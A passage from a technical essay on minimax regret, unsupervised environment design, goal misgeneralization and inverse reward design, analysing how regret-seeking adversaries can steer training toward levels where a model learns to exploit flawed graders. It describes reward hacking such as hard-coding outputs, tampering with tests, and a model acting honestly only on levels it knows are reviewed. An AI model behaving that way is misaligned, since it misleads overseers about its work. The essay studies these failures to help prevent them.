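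Average return has a different weakness, which is that it can favour policies that fail in some levels. In another example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy earns 75 in each of five levels, while five others each earn 100 in four levels and 0 in the remaining one. The five have the higher average, 80 compared with 75, but minimax regret selects the reliable policy because its highest regret is 25, compared with 100 for the others. Dennis and colleagues prove more generally that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread within either group.

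Regret doesn't measure how harmful a shortfall is. Marklund and colleagues make this objection to all measures based on the best possible performance. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0. A policy that earns 5 where 10 was possible has a regret of 5, and so does one that earns −4 where 1 was possible. The first is useful and the second does damage, but an adversary that maximises regret gives them equal priority.

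### How the adversary chooses levels

Unsupervised environment design is the automatic choice of levels to suit the current policy. Computing regret exactly requires the best policy for each level, which nobody has. The algorithm that Dennis and colleagues introduced, PAIRED, uses a second agent as a substitute:

1. The adversary builds a level, for example by placing the agent, the goal and then the obstacles one at a time.
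2. Two agents attempt the level several times. The protagonist is the one the designers want to train, and the antagonist provides the comparison.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the protagonist to lower this estimate, and the antagonist and adversary to raise it.
5. The adversary builds another level, and the cycle repeats.

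The adversary gains nothing from an unsolvable level, since both agents earn zero reward there. If faster solutions earn more, the adversary gains most from the easiest level the protagonist still fails. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder levels.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist together respond as well as possible to the protagonist's policy. Training may never reach such an equilibrium, but PAIRED still outperformed two other methods on a labyrinth designed by a person. Its agents succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained against a return-minimising adversary and 0% for agents trained with domain randomization.

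### Learning the wrong goal from a correct reward

Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply minimax regret to goal misgeneralization. They call the wrong goal a "proxy goal". For example, a mouse might learn to go to the corner where the cheese usually is, instead of to the cheese. Unlike a proxy reward, a proxy goal isn't used to train the mouse.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal has a true return more than C below the best possible. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share after deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing.

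Theorem 1 concerns average return, on a scale from 0 to 1. If α is no larger than a tolerance ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training but pursues the proxy goal and falls more than βC short of the best after deployment. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

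For example, let α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5. The policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance, and more than 0.45 after deployment. The theorem shows only that a near-perfect training score doesn't rule out this policy, not that training will find it.

Theorem 2 shows that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also has a true return within ε of the best possible after deployment, for any mix of levels. The model can see which level it is in, so one policy can act optimally in each level, which makes the minimum worst-case regret 0. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore falls at most ε short of the best return in every level, and so in any mix of them. In the example, the loss after deployment is now at most 0.02. The rarity of distinguishing levels no longer matters, because the adversary can choose them with any frequency.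 If the adversary falls short of the highest regret by up to η, the bound becomes ε + η.

### Mice, cheese and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games. The last column gives the share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed in training before the mouse reliably pursued the true goal.

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
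| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys as well as opening chests | About 10% |

The experiments compared domain randomization with two regret-based adversaries, PLR and ACCEL. Both adversaries keep a store of levels with high estimated regret and train the mouse on them. PLR can only reuse levels drawn from the training distribution, while ACCEL also makes small edits to stored levels.

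Each adversary used two estimates of regret. The practical one subtracts the mouse's current average return from the highest return it has ever earned in that level. The other uses the exact best possible return instead, which can be computed for a small maze but not for most real tasks.

In the corner game, all the regret-based methods led the mouse to the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with the exact calculation was robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. It could also work without any distinguishing levels in the training distribution if its edits could create them. In the dish game, domain randomization prevented less misgeneralization after 1,500 million steps than most regret-based methods did within 200 million.

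The practical estimate of regret failed in the key game. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, the mouse rarely earns a high return by chance. The highest recorded return is therefore too low, and the level appears to have little regret even when the mouse is wasting time on keys. ACCEL did worse than domain randomization here, apparently because its greater freedom to edit levels let the biased estimates distort its choice of levels more.

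Poor regret estimates are a general problem in environment design. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that they can also lead an adversary to choose levels where the agent does badly because of randomness. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) found that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and proposed one that did better in its experiments.

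### When the grader is wrong

Even perfect estimates of regret depend on the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training has a reliable reward for the true goal in distinguishing levels, and they acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases. Reward hacking violates this assumption because the levels that separate an exploit from honest work are those where the grader rewards the exploit.

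Suppose there are two levels, one with a flaw in its grader and one without. In the flawed level, honest work scores 0.60, which is the best true return possible. An exploit there scores 1 but has a true return of 0. In the clean level, the model's honest work scores 0.90 and the best possible work scores 0.95.

| Level | Honest score | Best score | Regret according to the grader | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
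| Flawed | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The adversary picks the flawed level, where the model has nothing useful left to learn. The model then learns the exploit in training, which lowers its regret according to the grader from 0.40 to 0 but raises its true regret from 0 to 0.60. The adversary then moves to the clean level or, in a larger collection, to the next flawed one.

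For any policy that the grader scores correctly,

regret according to the grader = true regret + (best proxy return − best true return).

The term in brackets is the amount by which the best exploit's reward exceeds that of the best honest work. When the model is honest, the adversary therefore ranks levels partly by the size of this gap. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to make better adversaries. That helps if the reward is correct, but if it isn't, a better adversary will find more exploits.

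Theorem 2 still holds when the reward is flawed, but its guarantee then applies to the grader's score. With a tolerance of 0.01, the model must score at least 0.99 in the flawed level, so it has to use the exploit. Optimizing average return puts less pressure on the model to use rare exploits, because they add little to the average. If 1% of levels have this flaw, the best honest work loses only 0.004 on average, which is within the same tolerance. Minimax regret gives rare levels as much weight as common ones, which prevents goal misgeneralization but also removes this protection against rare exploits.

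Hiding the grader doesn't restore the protection. Suppose the model can't tell a lax grader from a strict one and can submit only once. Honest work scores 0.6 with either, while the exploit scores 1 with the lax grader and 0 with the strict one. If the model uses the exploit with probability p, its regret is 0.4 × (1 − p) with the lax grader and 0.6p with the strict one. Its worst-case regret is lowest at p = 0.4, where both values are 0.24. A minimax regret policy therefore tries the exploit in 40% of attempts, even if only one grader in a million is lax. A model that maximises average score, as in the Bayesian treatment of unseen environments, would work honestly unless more than 60% of graders were lax.

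No policy can get the worst-case regret below 0.24 here, so the adversary gains nothing by picking a third level with a regret of 0.20, and the model may never improve in that level. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed that learning can stagnate in this way. Their refinement selects among the minimax regret policies, and their algorithm, ReMiDi, continues learning after the worst-case regret has stopped falling. This fixes the stagnation but not the grader, so the further learning would still optimize the grader's score.

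### Environment design for language models

Developers of language models have begun to choose training prompts in similar ways. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a game between a "creator", which chooses and writes prompts, and a "solver", which answers them. The solver writes several answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. In the version that trains on fresh answers, the estimate of regret is the best score minus the average. The creator samples prompts in proportion to this estimate and writes variations on them.

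With this method, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, rose from 52.6% to 62.4% under one training algorithm and from 51.6% to 60.1% under another. The theory assumes that an oracle provides the reward, but the main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which can make mistakes.

A single exploit can make the creator pick a prompt much more often. Suppose the solver writes eight answers to a prompt, and seven honest ones score 0.6 while an exploit scores 1. The average is 0.65, so the estimated regret, which is the best score minus the average, is 0.35. For a clean prompt with an average of 0.90 and a best score of 0.95, the estimated regret is 0.05. The creator therefore samples the flawed prompt seven times as often, and then writes variations that may have the same flaw. Comparing exploit rates under this method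 and under uniform sampling, with the same reward model, would show how much the selection adds to the exploit rate.

Other methods avoid regret because it is hard to estimate. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability, favouring those an agent can sometimes solve but hasn't mastered. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) does the same with mathematics questions for language models. It proves that prioritising learnable questions maximises the policy's expected improvement, and its method needed a third as many steps to outperform training without it.

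Learnability has the same weakness as regret. A common measure is p × (1 − p), where p is the success rate according to the grader. A coding task that the model can't solve honestly has a learnability of zero until the model finds an exploit. Once the exploit works in half of attempts, learnability reaches its maximum of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a task that the model solves honestly 90% of the time. The task then loses priority only as the exploit works more often.

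*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) trains one language model to propose questions on a topic and another to answer them. It builds on asymmetric self-play, in which the proposer earns a reward when the solver fails. A proposer rewarded only for this could ask impossible questions, much like an adversary that minimises return.

### Using the search to find flaws

An adversary that is good at finding exploitable environments could be useful if nobody trains the main model on what it finds. Dennis and colleagues hoped that environment design would help detect troublesome cases before deployment. Developers could train a separate antagonist on the grader's score, in isolation, and rank environments by how far it outscores a trusted honest reference. In the two-level example, the flawed level ranks first, with a gap of 0.40 compared with 0.05 for the other level. People would then read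 the antagonist's attempts, because a large gap could also mean that the antagonist is better at the task.

The right repair depends on the flaw. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. Designers fix flawed rewards by changing what earns reward, such as by adding tests for other leap days in the date task. They fix underconstrained environments by removing bugs or enforcing rules they had left implicit, such as by deleting the later commits from the repository. After each repair, developers would need to search for loopholes again, since closing one may only make another the one that earns the most reward.

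Such a search will probably never find everything. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* points out that instructions in ordinary language can't list every forbidden action, and that realistic environments contain many tools and files an agent could misuse. Planting known loopholes, as that paper does, could help measure how thorough a search is. If a search finds 40 of 50 planted loopholes, it has probably missed some real ones too, and real ones may be harder to find.

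Another option is to keep training on the levels the adversary picks but pay for a better reward there, such as a careful review by experts. The theorem then becomes useful again. Suppose the trusted reward is never more than δ away from the true return for any policy in any level. A policy whose regret under the trusted reward is at most ε everywhere then has a true regret of at most

ε + 2δ,

because the error can make the best policy look worse by δ and the model's own policy look better by δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, the limit is 0.09. For the flawed grader in the example, δ is 1, so the bound says nothing.

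However, the reviewers can't check every level, and regret measured with the cheap grader is an unreliable guide to which ones to check. It flags the flawed level while the model is still honest. Once the model has learned the exploit, it earns the highest possible score there, so its apparent regret is zero and the level is no longer flagged. Developers would therefore also have to review levels where the model scores much higher than the honest reference, along with some chosen at random.

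The maze experiments don't show how many reviews are needed. The reward was correct in every maze level, so the results don't establish that accurate rewards in only 1% to 10% of levels would be enough. In a collection with flawed graders, the unreviewed levels may keep rewarding the exploit. A model that can tell which levels get reviewed could then work honestly only in those.

Minimax regret can also help designers decide what to ask users about their preferences. Dennis and colleagues cite earlier work by Regan and Boutilier that uses it this way in decision problems where the reward is only partly specified, so the uncertainty is about what the user wants instead of the layout of a maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels and look for behaviour that is safe despite that uncertainty.

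## Inferring one true reward from many flawed ones

An agent that treats the true goal as uncertain can get some evidence about it from a flawed reward. Designers usually try a reward, watch what the agent does, and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right. The finished reward is therefore good evidence about what they want in the environments they tried, but poor evidence about anything else. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds a formal method on this idea and compares it to ordinary conversation, where "some of the apples are red" usually implies that some aren't, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all".

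### What a designer's choice reveals

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to pick a proxy if the behaviour it produces in the training environment is good by her true reward:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training).

The number β measures her skill. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a high β she nearly always picks one of the best proxies. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

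P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward) × P(true reward).

In the paper's main example, a robot has to cross open ground to reach a target, and its designer forgets that it might meet lava. The following numbers are invented. Each square of dirt carries a penalty of 1. On the training map, the robot can cross four squares of dirt or two of grass. The designer's proxy has a penalty of 3 per square for grass and none for lava, so the robot takes the dirt. The true penalty per square might be 1 or 3 for grass and 0 or 5 for lava, and all four combinations are equally likely at first. Suppose that β = 1, and that half of the available proxies lead the robot over dirt and half over grass.

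| True cost of grass | True cost of lava | Chance of picking a proxy that leads over dirt | Probability after seeing the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The robot is now 88% sure that the true reward penalizes grass, but the probability that it penalizes lava is still 50%. With a more skilled designer (β = 3), the probability for grass rises to 99.8%, but the probability for lava stays at 50% because the training map had no lava on it.

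On a new map, the robot can cross two squares of lava or six of dirt. If it takes the proxy literally, it crosses the lava, which carries no penalty. It also crosses the lava if it maximises expected return, because the lava route has an expected return of −5 and the dirt route −6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst reward it considers plausible. The lava route could then return −10, so the robot takes the dirt. They admit that this caution also keeps the robot away from unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

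They also tested a simple kind of reward hacking. Two sensors agreed about the terrain during training, but in the test some squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that followed the proxy literally could go to these squares, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors agreed on. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. The method still avoided lava when the designer's reward used those measurements directly, but it did much worse when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier.

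Another way to fill the gaps is to ask the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a flight-booking agent whose user, Alice, penalises price and stopovers but forgets overnight flights, because the agent never picked one in training. The method asks her to choose between two rewards, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but choosing the second reveals the dislike of overnight flights that her original proxy left out. In simulations, five small questions of this kind were enough to beat ordinary inverse reward design in new environments, though a program answered them instead of a person.

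### One proxy for each environment

A designer with several training environments normally looks for one reward that works in all of them, and fixing the behaviour in one often spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and then combine them:

P(true reward | all proxies) ∝ P(true reward) × Π P(proxyᵢ | true reward, environment i).

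Suppose the robot's designer adds a second training map, with the same choice between two squares of lava and six of dirt, and writes a proxy that leads the robot over the dirt. The probability that she would write such a proxy is 0.98 if the penalty for lava is 5, but only 0.002 if there is no penalty. Her choice therefore raises the probability that lava is penalized from 50% to 99.7%. The second proxy doesn't have to account for grass, because the first already does.

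Ratner and colleagues tested the method on 30 people who set rewards for grid maps and 60 who set them for a robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Across the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time than joint design on average and led to behaviour with 69.8% less regret in new environments. However, the experimenters showed participants the path they wanted, so participants didn't have to decide what good behaviour was. Separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant types of terrain. With two or all five, it did about as well as joint design. It also saved a significant amount of time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

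### When the errors are independent

The product in the formula is valid only if the designer's mistakes in different environments are independent, given the true reward. In the grass example, a proxy that leads over dirt multiplies the odds that grass is costly by about 7.4 (0.88 / 0.12), and one that leads over grass divides them by the same factor. With ten such maps, seven correct proxies and three mistaken ones still give odds of about 3,000 to 1 in favour of the truth, so designers can make many mistakes and still get a good estimate.

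If the designer instead makes one mistake and copies it into all ten proxies, the formula gives odds of nearly 500 million to 1 in favour of the wrong answer, when the evidence justifies only 7.4 to 1. Graders for language models often share harnesses and judges, so applying the formula to them could produce similar false confidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list the assumption of independent errors among their model's limitations.

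Proxies can also conflict. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of someone who says she wants avocado toast but usually eats cake. Every possible true reward explains one of these two observations badly, so the product of the two likelihoods is tiny for every reward, and rescaling the products to add up to 1 can give nonsense. The paper's method instead simulates agents that switch between the two rewards in varying proportions, and infers which single rewards would explain each mixture. In a cooking game, an agent unsure whether to make cake or toast should make the dough that both need and then stop, which agents using this method usually did.

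The method also guarantees that optimising any of the inferred rewards does at least as well, by the true reward, as optimising the worse of the two originals. But if both originals lead to the same bad behaviour, so does every inferred reward. A more cautious version avoids some of these failures by also considering rewards that take some features from one original and some from the other. This caution makes the agent less useful when the originals are right. For example, if both originals also give a small amount of reward for pasta, the agent leaves the flour untouched in case the person really wants pasta.

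### A shared part behind different tasks

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, don't require every task to have the same reward. They split the reward in task t into two parts,

θ + Rₜ,

where Rₜ is specific to the task and known, and θ is the same in every task and unknown. For a self-driving car, Rₜ might reward parking in a space, while θ covers courtesy, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. The agent learns θ by watching what a person does, not by reading proxies. (Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning.)

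One task can't identify θ, because infinitely many rewards would explain the same behaviour. If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find θ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Suppose the person can stay in a state or move to a reference state worth 0, and the unknown value of staying is −0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. With a task reward of 0 for staying, the person leaves, so the value is below 0. With a task reward of 0.5, the person still leaves, so the value is below −0.5. With 0.75, the person stays, so the value is above −0.75. Seven demonstrations locate the value to within 0.01, and the agent can search for the values of all states at the same time.

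Amin and Singh showed earlier, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that changing only how actions lead to new states is also enough. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), two environments are typically enough if the person's choices follow a particular random pattern and the environments differ in the right way.

An agent that can't choose its tasks gets a weaker guarantee. It keeps a set of possible values for θ, acts on the one at the centre, and sees a demonstration only when its behaviour falls short by more than ε. Each mistake rules out roughly half of the remaining set. With d unknown values, it makes at most

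2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

mistakes, which is about 1,065 for d = 10 and ε = 0.1. This limits the number of mistakes but doesn't ensure that the agent ever learns θ. If the same task keeps coming up, the agent can perform it perfectly and still make a mistake in the first unfamiliar one.

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, found a similar problem in practice. Learning from a single task produced an agent that behaved well, but the inferred reward was useless for training a new agent. When they learned from several tasks at once, the inferred reward could train new agents successfully.

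This split suits language models better than a single reward does. Fixing a date function and answering a question about a PDF have little in common, but the designers presumably want the model to avoid cheating in both, by leaving the tests alone in the first and not misleading the judge in the second. Demonstrations can reveal this shared part of the reward only if the person had a chance to cheat and didn't. If a programmer never had access to the tests, their work provides no evidence about tampering, just as a map without lava provides no evidence about lava.

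### A reward that fits the data and still fails

More data about the reward doesn't guarantee a good policy either. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that the standard estimate of the reward approaches the true reward as comparisons accumulate, if the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The paper also constructs a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximises this estimate has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons people make.

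The two results are compatible because they measure error differently. The estimate becomes accurate on the kinds of comparison that are common in the data, while the policy picks the highest-scoring action, which the data may barely cover. Suppose a reward model is exactly right on 9,999 of 10,000 equally common answers, and gives the remaining one a score of 1 when it is worth 0. Its average error is 0.0001. If the best honest answer is worth 0.9, a policy that maximises the score picks the wrongly scored answer and has a regret of 0.9.

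Zhu and colleagues show that pessimism fixes the problem they construct. Their method considers all rewards that fit the data reasonably well and picks the policy with the best worst case, much as the cautious robot does with lava. If the exploit has an estimated reward of 1 but a worst case of 0.4, and honest work has an estimated reward of 0.9 and a worst case of 0.85, the method picks honest work. Regret then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The general guarantee still requires the data to cover good behaviour well. It also requires the plausible rewards to include the true one, so the method can miss a mistake that all the human raters make.

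### Where language-model training differs

As *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes it, reinforcement learning for language models maximises the expected proxy reward, with no step in which the model infers what that reward is evidence of. Human feedback involves some inference, because the reward model estimates what people want, but training then treats that estimate as the goal. When the reward comes from unit tests, there is no such inference.

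A capable model can probably work out that the designers of the date task want a correct leap-year rule. But hard-coding the date earns more reward than repairing the rule, so training pushes the model away from acting on this inference. For inverse reward design to help, the developers would have to infer the intended reward themselves and train the model on it.

The developers would also have to choose carefully which behaviour to treat as approved. Inverse reward design assumes that a proxy produces good behaviour in the training environment, but language models find exploits in the training environments themselves. If the developers calculate what the date tests lead to and get hard-coding, the formula will count this as evidence that they wanted hard-coding. They can avoid this because the definition uses the designer's own model of the agent. If they wrote the tests while watching a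 weaker model repair the rule, they approved of the repair, so the repair is the behaviour to put into the formula. Laidlaw and colleagues' reference policy has a similar role.

Choosing the set of possible true rewards is also difficult. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent rewards as weighted sums of features, and warn that the method can't work well unless its prior includes something close to the true reward. Nobody has a list of features that covers programming, office work and questions about documents.

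The calculation also takes a lot of compute. Judging how likely a proxy was requires knowing how the agent would have behaved under each alternative. For each one, that means solving another planning problem on a small map, and it could mean another training run for a language model. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), which searches for environments where the current proxy is likely to fail and asks the designer about them, describes the straightforward combination with reinforcement learning as intractable, even for robots.

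A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no direct application of inverse reward design to language models. The closest work uses only part of the idea. According to its title, *IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour rather than from the designers' proxies, to detect and mitigate reward hacking. Liu and colleagues' worst-case method has a version for rewards made of known features. It lists the feature weights in the worst case, so designers can see which errors in the proxy would do the most damage. But it starts from a single proxy and doesn't combine evidence from several environments.
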